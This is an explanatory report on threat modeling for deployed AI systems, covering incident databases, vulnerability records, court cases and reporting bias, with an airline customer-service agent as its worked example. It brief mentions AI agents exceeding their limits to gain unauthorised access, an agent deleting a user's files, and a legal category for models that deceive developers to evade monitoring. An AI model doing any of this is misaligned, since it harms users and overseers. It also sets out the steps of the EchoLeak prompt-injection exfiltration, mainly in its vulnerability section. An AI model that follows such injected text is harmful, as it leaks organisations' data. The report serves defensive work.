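# Incident-driven and taxonomy-driven threat modeling for deployed AI systems

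## Threat models and the two sources they draw on

A threat model is a structured list of what can go wrong with a system, how it could happen, what harm it could cause and how to counter it. The practice comes from software security. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) credits many Microsoft employees with important early work on it from about 1999 to 2012. Engineers now also apply it to AI systems.

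For an AI system already in use, the threats in a threat model can come from two sources. In incident-driven threat modeling, a team starts from documented failures of similar systems, which it finds in incident databases, vulnerability records and court cases. In taxonomy-driven threat modeling, the team takes a published catalogue of threats, such as ATLAS or one of the OWASP Top 10 lists, and checks its system against each heading.

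OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, says a threat model usually has four parts besides the list of threats: a description of the system, assumptions that someone can check later, an action for each threat, and a way to validate the model and confirm that the actions worked.

### The four questions

Most methods of threat modeling answer four questions, which Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014.

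Teams answer "What are we working on?" by describing the system, often with a data flow diagram, which shows the components and the data that passes between them. An earlier wording was "What are you building?", which appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, an excerpt from Shostack's book on threat modeling. Shostack dropped "building" because it pushes a team to analyse everything, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The wider question still has some merit for a deployed AI system. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* reports that many teams see AI systems fail in the gaps between components more often than at the obvious boundaries, and a team that looks at one component at a time will tend to miss those gaps. Shostack worries that as the view gets larger, the team can act on a smaller share of what it finds.

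The answers to "What can go wrong?" form the list of threats, and the choice between incidents and catalogues matters most at this step. The question is deliberately worded in plain language, which lets people without security training answer it and avoids arguments over what counts as a threat.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, gives four kinds of answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A team can eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Microsoft expects some risk to remain in AI systems after every countermeasure, because the same input can produce different outputs, and it advises designers to limit how much damage a wrong action can do.

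The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram and some threats existed. Shostack now also asks whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over time. OWASP suggests revisiting the threat model after a security incident. Incidents can therefore both supply threats for the model and test it, but a team that uses the same incidents for both learns little from the test.

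### Incidents, vulnerabilities, techniques and categories

Incident databases, vulnerability registers and catalogues of attacks hold different kinds of item, but it is easy to count them together as if they were the same. EchoLeak, for example, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that runs on a language model. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and the assistant might follow them when it later read the message and leak the company's internal data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak by its CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of software vulnerabilities.

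| Unit | What one item is | What it would be for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has | The flaw in Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 |
| Attack technique | A general way for an attacker to reach a goal | Prompt injection through content that the model reads |
| Attack | One attempt to steal, expose, alter or misuse something of value | One crafted email to one company |
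| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The email arrives and a filter stops it |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm | The email arrives, whether data leaks or a filter prevents it |
| Risk category | A heading that groups similar threats or harms | "Disclosure of confidential information" |

Prompt injection, in the second row, is input that makes a language model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The word "technique" comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In its *Get Started* guide, a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is the method, and a procedure is one specific implementation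 of that method. For EchoLeak, the procedure would be the exact wording and formatting of one email.

If a researcher reports the flaw and the vendor repairs it before anyone exploits it, there is one vulnerability and no incidents. Suppose instead that an attacker sends the email to forty companies first, and it succeeds at ten of them while filters stop it at the other thirty. There is still one vulnerability and one technique, but there are now forty attacks, ten of which caused harm and thirty of which were near misses. An incident database might record them as forty entries or one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports no agreement on whether repeat occurrences of the same failure count once or many times. Any comparison between the number of incidents and the number of techniques therefore depends on how repeats are counted.

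A vulnerability is a condition, not a small or early incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate conditions from events. A flaw inside a system is a hazard, and the combination of that system with an outside environment that could trigger the flaw is a situation. Both are conditions and can last for years with nothing happening. Only events, which include near misses and harm events, count as incidents.

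Other bodies define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, counts "an alleged harm or near harm event". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm for an incident and has a separate class of "hazards". An OECD hazard can be an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so Wei and Heim use the word differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's "serious incident" also excludes near misses. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes at least one kind of event that need not have caused harm yet, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. From here on, this report uses "incident" in the AIID's broad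 sense, which includes near misses.

### Why start from incidents, and why from a catalogue

Starting from incidents has the advantage that each recorded failure is known to be possible. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, value incident records because they show who was harmed and how, whereas a catalogue offers theoretical categories. Deployment also reveals failures that testing misses. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction, assembles its tools and data sources while it runs. The combination that led to an incident may never have existed during testing.

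The weakness of this approach is that the record is incomplete, and a new kind of system has hardly any record at all. A short record can also be hard to interpret. Research on attacks against AI is extensive, but Pustozerova and colleagues find relatively few documented cases in operation, and they cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and other cheap, reliable methods. They still conclude that defenders should prepare for attacks on AI, because the potential impact is high and agents may amplify it. Incident counts cannot settle whether that effort is justified, since the answer depends on how fast attackers' incentives will change.

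A catalogue lets a team ask about failures that none of its members has seen, and two teams that use the same one will at least have asked the same questions. W3C describes three ways to apply such a list to a diagram. The team can consider every threat to each component, consider the threats to each data flow between components, or take each threat and look for where it applies.

Taxonomy-driven threat modeling can produce a very long list of possible threats. The September 2025 version of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 66 techniques. Checking each one against a system with seven components means considering 7 × 66 = 462 pairs, not counting data flows or sub-techniques. Many of the pairs will be irrelevant, and some of the techniques may never be used against a real system. OWASP warns that evaluating every possible combination of attacker, attack, vulnerability and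 impact is often a waste of effort, and MITRE tells users of ATT&CK not to aim for complete coverage. An opinion piece on AI threat modeling in Infosecurity Magazine uses ATLAS and the OWASP lists for only one of its four questions, what can go wrong, and uses other frameworks for the other three.

In practice, each approach contains some of the other. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as based on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to test them. One of its case studies is an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios, nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about catalogues.

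MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique in ATLAS. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. ATLAS can therefore include attacks that no threat actor has yet tried. Catalogues also change as evidence comes in. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* calls the first version, from April 2025, largely forward-looking, and presents the revision as based on lessons from a year of red teaming.

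Incident databases also borrow from taxonomies. The AIID hosts several sets of labels, some for the type of harm and some for the technical cause, though Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Because each source borrows from the other, a match between an incident and a catalogue entry is weaker evidence than it looks. If MITRE added a technique to ATLAS because of a particular attack, the match between them doesn't show that MITRE anticipated the attack.

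The two approaches still differ in where they start. An incident-driven team starts with an incident elsewhere and asks whether its own system could fail the same way, while a taxonomy-driven team starts with a general category and works out what it would mean for the system being modeled.

### Failures with and without an attacker

Some definitions of threat modeling assume an attacker. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, threat modeling involves modeling the "attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. OWASP defines threats more broadly to include incidental events, such as the failure of a storage device.

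The wider idea is important for AI systems because a model can cause harm that nobody intends. Microsoft describes users who are not attacking the system but who treat a model's output as expert judgment, use it for purposes its designers never had in mind, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot.

Security catalogues mostly leave out failures that involve no attacker. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) observes that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely excludes unfairness, unintended behaviour and data drift, a gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate. It adds that these problems often carry the higher operational risk. The AIID also covers failures without malicious intent. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition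 system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. A team that relies on ATLAS alone would have no category for either incident.

The distinction is not always clear. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The steps resemble an attack, and a security catalogue might describe them well, but no outside attacker started them, so looking for a culprit's motive would not help explain them.

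The two kinds of failure also call for different reasoning about frequency. Without an attacker, the expected number of failures is roughly the failure rate per interaction multiplied by the number of interactions. Microsoft notes that a behaviour that appears once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. At 2,000 interactions a day, the same rate gives about one failure every 500 days. This estimate doesn't hold when an attacker searches for the rare input that triggers the failure and then sends it repeatedly.

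### An example system: the airline agent

The methods are easier to compare on a single system, such as an airline's customer-service agent that reads email, searches company documents and can issue refunds. In its *Complete AI threat modeling* guidance, Microsoft asks teams to document data flows, trust boundaries (points where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust) and the permissions of each tool. W3C recommends a short identifier for every component. The airline's description of its agent might look like this.

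| ID | Component | What it does or holds | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Mailbox | Receives about 2,000 customer emails a day, some with attachments | Read every message; send replies |
| C2 | Prompt builder | Joins the airline's standing instructions, the email thread and any retrieved text into one input | Nothing directly; this software runs before each call to the model |
| C3 | Language model | Writes replies and requests the use of tools; an outside company hosts it | Request a search, a booking lookup or a refund |
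| C4 | Document search | Covers fare rules, refund policy, staff procedures and notes on past complaints | Read every document; change none |
| C5 | Booking system | Holds names, contact details, itineraries and payment status | Look up any booking by its number; change none |
| C6 | Refund tool | Returns money to the card that paid for the booking | Refund up to $300 per request without approval |
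| C7 | Log | Stores messages, searches and tool requests | Add entries; delete none |

A typical case runs as follows:

1. A customer's email arrives in the mailbox (C1), and the prompt builder (C2) passes it to the model (C3) with the airline's instructions.
2. The model requests a document search (C4) and a booking lookup (C5). The prompt builder adds the results to the model's next input.
3. If the model decides that a refund is due, it sends a booking number and an amount to the refund tool (C6). Above $300, the request waits for an employee's approval.
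4. The model writes a reply, and the mailbox sends it without human review.
5. The log (C7) records each step.

Data crosses the airline's boundary in three places. Anyone with an email address can write to the mailbox, the model's host receives everything the prompt builder assembles, and the refund tool sends payment orders to a bank. The airline also assumes, but has not yet checked, that only employees can add documents to the search index and that the refund tool rejects any request for more than the customer paid.

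## What gets recorded when a deployed AI system fails

Incident databases, vulnerability registers, court files and compulsory reports cover different events and record different details, so a team that reads only one of them will miss a lot. If the airline's agent promises a refund that the fare rules do not allow, the mistake may reach the public through a news story or a lawsuit, or it may never become known outside the airline. If a researcher shows that hidden text in an email can trigger refunds, the flaw may get a number in a vulnerability register instead. A few kinds of failure also create a legal duty to report.

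### The AI Incident Database

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) because companies had no shared record of AI failures and were repeating each other's mistakes. Its models were the CVE system and aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor attributes part of that fall to the industry's habit of archiving and studying its failures. The database's intended users were product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. A risk officer about to launch automatic translation, for example, could search for "translate" and find the case of a user whom police arrested after software translated "good morning" as "attack them".

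An aviation record contains flight data and the results of an expert investigation. The AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC, instead rely mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and editors review it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024.

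*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules for including an event in the database. An editor needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a built-in safeguard worked as designed, editors usually leave the event out.

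For the airline's agent, the rules would give roughly these results:

| What happens | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer buys a ticket because the agent wrongly promises a later refund, and loses money | Incident | A wrong answer led to a real loss |
| The agent gives the same wrong answer, but nobody relies on it | Usually an "issue" or a product error | No harm followed |
| A researcher triggers a refund with hidden text on a test copy | Issue | The test had no real target |
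| An attacker's email makes the agent request too large a refund, and the refund tool rejects it | Usually no incident | A built-in safeguard worked |
| The agent pays the attacker, but an employee at the bank stops the payment | Incident (near harm) | Someone outside the system prevented the loss |
| The agent goes offline for a day | Outside the database's scope | Ordinary inconvenience does not count as harm |

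An EchoLeak email stopped by a filter is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but it usually doesn't count as an incident in the AI Incident Database. The database therefore contains little evidence about which safeguards work, which is a gap for threat modelers.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' short account of one event. If a customer sues a year after the event, the lawsuit normally becomes another report on the same incident. Krawczyk and colleagues give figures of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026, or about four reports per incident. By mid-November, entry numbers had reached 1828. The actual number of entries may be slightly different, since editors can retire a number when they merge duplicates.

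For each incident, editors at the AI Incident Database write a title and a description of about 500 characters, enter a date, and name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. If nobody knows when the harm occurred, editors may use the date of a lawsuit, of the first public report or, as a last resort, of the article itself. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. A chart of incidents by date can therefore mix the dates of harms with the dates of lawsuits and articles.

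A threat modeler can usually learn from an incident entry who was harmed, what kind of system was involved and roughly how the harm happened. The technical cause is much harder to find. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of accidents with the same model of self-driving vehicle often lack the technical details that would distinguish one accident from another.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026. In one, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. The case is relevant to the airline because its agent also reads text from strangers and can move money. To find out whether the bot had a spending limit, or whether a human approval step would have stopped the transfer, the team would have to read the attached reports, which may not have the answers if no journalist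 asked.

Entry counts are a poor measure of how often something happens. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present the counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of reporting bias.

### News monitors and specialised collections

The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AIID, because software does most of the work. In November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of incidents in the AIID. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

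1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into an "event", and passes on the events with AI-related tags.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. Language models label each article separately, and the most common label wins. An event that started as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe hazards.
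4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its definition of a hazard also covers many stories that describe no failure. In November 2026 the hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data centre components, neither of which would help the airline with its agent.

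The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be grouped as a separate event. A single failure can therefore appear again when a government responds to it. One entry dated November 10, 2026 reports Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. The monitor labels the entry an incident, although the news that day was the government's decision.

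For threat modeling, the monitor is most useful as a source of leads. It covers many countries and picks up small cases quickly. In one, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task, though the professor later recovered the files. A team that finds such a case should read the original article before drawing conclusions about the cause.

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". As with the AIID, anyone can submit an entry and someone reviews it before publication. AIAAIC has a wider scope because it also includes controversies. Agarwal and Nene note that one entry, about Adobe training its image generator Firefly on competitors' images, counts as an incident only under some definitions. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), they report that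 AIAAIC contained 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

The AIID and AIAAIC repositories are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene found that they share only six fields: the incident's number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC also recorded the sector, country, technology and purpose of the system, which makes it easier to find systems like one's own. The AIID recorded who suffered the harm, but AIAAIC gave only paying members access to its data on harms, at least in 2024.

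*AI Hacking Incidents* is a newer, narrower collection that covers only cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. By November 17, 2026, it contained 289 attacks, 177 of them from that year. Its compilers graded the evidence for 146 attacks as "confirmed", meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. They graded another 110 as "strong", meaning that a credible security firm or agency inferred that they did, for instance from the style of the code. The remaining 33 were "suspected", with thin or second-hand evidence.

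These grades are helpful because the AIID has no comparable scale, but they only concern whether the attackers used AI, not how much damage the attacks did. For 201 of the 289 attacks, the evidence also comes from a single independent publisher.

An attack that uses AI need not target an AI system. Cloning an executive's voice to commit a crime qualifies even if the victim's company uses no AI. The airline can learn from such cases what kind of messages its mailbox may receive, but usually not how its own model will respond to them. In 197 of the attacks, AI only assisted a human, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own.

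Security companies also keep collections, such as Orca's archive of security events involving AI agents. A company that sells protection has a commercial interest in which events it publicises and how serious they appear, so it makes sense to use a vendor's archive to find cases and then check the original reports.

### Vulnerability records

A CVE record usually starts when someone reports a flaw to an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. For a large vendor's products, this is normally the vendor. If the organisation accepts the flaw as a vulnerability, it reserves a number and later publishes a short record with a description, the affected product and at least one reference. Other organisations can then attach severity scores and further analysis to the same number. The CVE list had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote in 2020, and it has more than doubled since.

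EchoLeak shows how much, and how little, such a record contains. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. Their attack did not require the victim to click on anything:

1. The attacker words the hidden instructions as if they were addressed to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets the email through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the company's data for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
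3. The model follows the hidden instructions. It takes sensitive information from the material in front of it and adds it to the web address of an image, in a link format that another filter misses.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. The browser may only contact approved sites, but the attacker routes the request through an approved Microsoft service, which passes the data on.

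Microsoft numbered the flaw CVE-2025-32711 and scored its severity 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, published the record in June 2025 and said no customers had been affected.

The CVE record's one-sentence description mentions command injection in Copilot and the disclosure of information over a network, but none of the four steps above. The airline's team would learn far more from the researchers' own account, for example that an image link in one of the agent's replies could carry data out in the same way.

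Neither document shows how likely such an attack is. A severity score describes how bad the consequences could be and how easily an attacker could cause them, so a flaw can score 9.3 with no known victims. For evidence of real attacks, a team can check the separate list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The AI Incident Database generally treats an unexploited flaw, such as EchoLeak, as an issue rather than an incident, so a team that looks only at incidents could miss it. But users can search issues and incidents together.

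Flaws in a model's behaviour do not fit the CVE system well. A CVE record names a product and, where possible, the affected versions, and its readers expect a fix that removes the weakness. A jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules, may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Further training may make it rarer but not eliminate it, and a company that hosts a model can change the model without changing its name. Many harmful behaviours, such as unfair scoring of job applicants, also do not break any security rule. EchoLeak fitted the system better because it let outsiders obtain private data from a named product that Microsoft could repair.

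The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a wider range of flaws, including bias and poor performance. One of its reports describes a sentiment model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. A CVE record would not normally cover this kind of bias. However, Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website, and they note that it covers model development, not deployment.

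### Court files

A court file can contain evidence that no journalist has seen, such as complete conversations, internal emails and contracts. Each side first sets out its claims in the pleadings, then produces evidence that the other can challenge. If the case reaches a ruling, the court decides which disputed facts to accept. Many cases settle before then, and the public may see only the allegations. For example, the complaints in lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm quote users' conversations at length, but the plaintiffs chose the quotations.

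British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

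The file contains details that would be hard to get elsewhere. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In an email, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and promised to pass the problem on so that the airline could update the chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

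A threat modeler who uses the case should keep track of which statements the tribunal accepted:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The chatbot told Moffatt that a later application was possible | Finding, based on the screenshot |
| Moffatt relied on the answer and paid more as a result | Finding |
| Air Canada took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | The tribunal found that it had not |
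| The chatbot was responsible for its own actions | The tribunal's reading of Air Canada's argument, which it rejected |
| A language model invented the refund rule | Not established; Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked |

The last row matters most for the airline in the example. The chatbot in the case may have made up the policy, but it may equally have repeated outdated text that somebody had written for it. If the airline's agent made the same mistake, the fault might lie in the model (C3) or in an old document in the search index (C4), and the remedies would be quite different. The ruling supports adding "the agent states a refund rule that does not exist, and a customer relies on it" to the list of threats, but the team can't learn from it which component to fix.

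The ruling also has limited legal weight because the tribunal handles small claims, decides which version of events is more probable, and does not bind other courts. Its findings are still firmer than the claims in a complaint, and the AIID's editors make a similar distinction in their titles. They use words such as "allegedly" for a pending lawsuit, state a court's formal finding directly, and still describe wrongdoing as alleged if the parties settle without an admission.

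### Reports that the law requires

Contributions to the AIID and AIAAIC are voluntary, and a lawsuit depends on someone willing to sue. Several recent laws instead require companies to report certain failures to a public authority.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
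| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours |
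| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later |

California's definition covers four kinds of incident: the deception of a developer mentioned earlier, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and access to or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that when New York adopted this definition, it dropped an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

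Few of the failures the airline has to worry about would meet any of these conditions. The EU does not class an ordinary customer-service agent as high-risk, and the airline does not develop frontier models. The airline would not have to report a wrong refund or a misleading answer under these laws, although older privacy law could require it to report a leak of passengers' data. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have required a report of EchoLeak either, as long as nobody was exploiting it. The compulsory reports will therefore mostly cover severe harms, the largest models and active attacks on software.

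Providers' reports of serious incidents may contain better technical information than any of the public databases. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's draft template for these reports, which asks for the product's serial or batch number and its software version. The provider must say what went wrong and give a likely cause, but can leave the definitive cause for a final report. News stories tend to lack these details.

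Outsiders will not see most of these reports. The AI Act does not require authorities to publish them, and California exempts its reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The summary could show the airline's team that a type of failure has occurred, but it would probably omit the sequence of events that a threat model needs. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to national security response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA can add a vulnerability to a public European database once a fix is available, so some of these flaws will eventually be made public in much the same form as a CVE record.

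## Why reported incidents are a biased sample

Many AI failures never reach a public record, and those that do are not typical of the rest. A team that treats the records as a fair sample may rank its threats in the wrong order. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, faced the same problem when he studied how well American aircraft survived enemy fire during the Second World War, because only the planes that returned could be inspected for damage.

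### Wald's missing aircraft

In the popular story, the military planned to add armour where returning bombers had the most holes, but Wald told them to protect the engines, where holes were rare, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds very little evidence for the best parts of this story, and Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had devised ways to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

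In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) gives an example in which 380 of 400 planes return. The military knows how many hits each returning plane took, and Wald estimates the hits on the 20 that did not return. Mangel and Samaniego reused this example in their 1984 account of the method.

| Hits | Planes that returned | Estimated planes lost on that hit |
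|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

Wald assumed that enemy fire caused every loss and that each hit was equally dangerous, however many the plane had already taken. Call the chance of surviving one hit q. If 32 planes returned with one hit, then 32/q planes would have had exactly one hit if the bullets had been harmless. For two hits the number is 20/q², and so on. These numbers must add up to the 80 planes that took at least one hit:

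32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. Someone who looked only at the returning planes would count 102 hits, none of them fatal.

The same reasoning applies to the parts of a plane. In another of Wald's hypothetical data sets, planes survive about 93% of hits, and 45 of the 399 hits on returning planes (11%) are on the engines. Suppose that engines, given their size, should receive 15% of all hits. The shortfall on returning planes implies that a plane survives only about 70% of engine hits, compared with about 97% of hits elsewhere.

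Wald could make these corrections because the military knew how many planes had set out. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many conversations or decisions went wrong, or even how many there were, so outsiders have no total from which to subtract the recorded failures.

### Three gaps in the record

People use "survivorship bias" for three different gaps in the record of AI failures, and each gap calls for a different response.

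Some failures leave nobody able to report them, which makes them the closest parallel to Wald's lost planes. If a person dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, people may not connect the death to the chatbot unless relatives find and read the chat history. This gap is probably small for most current AI harms, because someone usually survives to describe what happened, but it would matter a great deal for an event that ended record-keeping.

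Under-reporting, in which people could report a failure but don't, is much more common. Suppose the airline's agent wrongly tells a passenger that a ticket is not refundable. The passenger may believe it, lose the money and never learn that anything went wrong. If the agent instead promises a refund that the airline doesn't offer, the passenger finds out when the airline refuses to pay. False promises are therefore more likely to become public than wrong refusals, even if wrong refusals are more common.

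*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that failed attacks also go unreported and that attackers do not declare their attempts. Partly for this reason, it could not establish a trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Failed attacks are missing because a defence worked, which OWASP calls the defence effect, so unlike the missing planes, they can't be assumed to be the worst cases. If the airline removed its email filter because no attack had succeeded, attacks might start to succeed.

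The airline can partly fill the last two gaps from its own data. It could look for wrong refusals by checking a random sample of the agent's replies against the fare rules, and for failed attacks by searching the records of its email filter and refund tool. Public databases are unlikely to contain either kind of event.

### The reporting filter

An event has to pass six stages before it appears in a public incident database, according to an appendix to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The airline's wrong refusal could drop out at any stage.

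| Stage | What has to happen | How the wrong refusal could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The passenger believes the agent |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | The passenger thinks an employee wrote the email |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and it survives | The passenger deletes the email |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The passenger complains only to the airline, which pays |
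| Capture | The database picks up the report | The story runs in a local newspaper that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes complaints in general, with no specific event |

Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to be reported, especially if they clearly involve AI and the victims speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. The appendix gives the examples of a chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media and a self-driving car in a fatal collision that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias revealed by a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being reported, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet for national security reasons.

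Slow and widely spread harms are the least likely to become reported incidents. In the appendix's example, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. These ratings are judgments, since nobody has measured how likely a harm is to pass each stage towards being reported.

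The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over years may fall outside their scope even if it is well known. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, give the example of a gradual loss of critical thinking. They also suspect that deepfake impersonations are over-represented because they are sensational and easy to understand. Employees who use AI against their employer's rules have a reason to hide it, and companies have little incentive to publish the problems they find during development and testing.

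These differences could distort a threat model considerably. When Li and colleagues classified 499 incidents involving generative AI, they found malicious use in 198 and a failure of safety guardrails in only 13. Malicious use may really be more common. But anyone online can see a deepfake of a politician, while often only the developer can tell that a guardrail failed.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one harm is easy to notice and has a 0.9 chance of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. Another harm is ten times as common but has only a 0.5 chance at each stage.

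| | Conspicuous harm | Quiet harm |
|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 1,000 | 10,000 |
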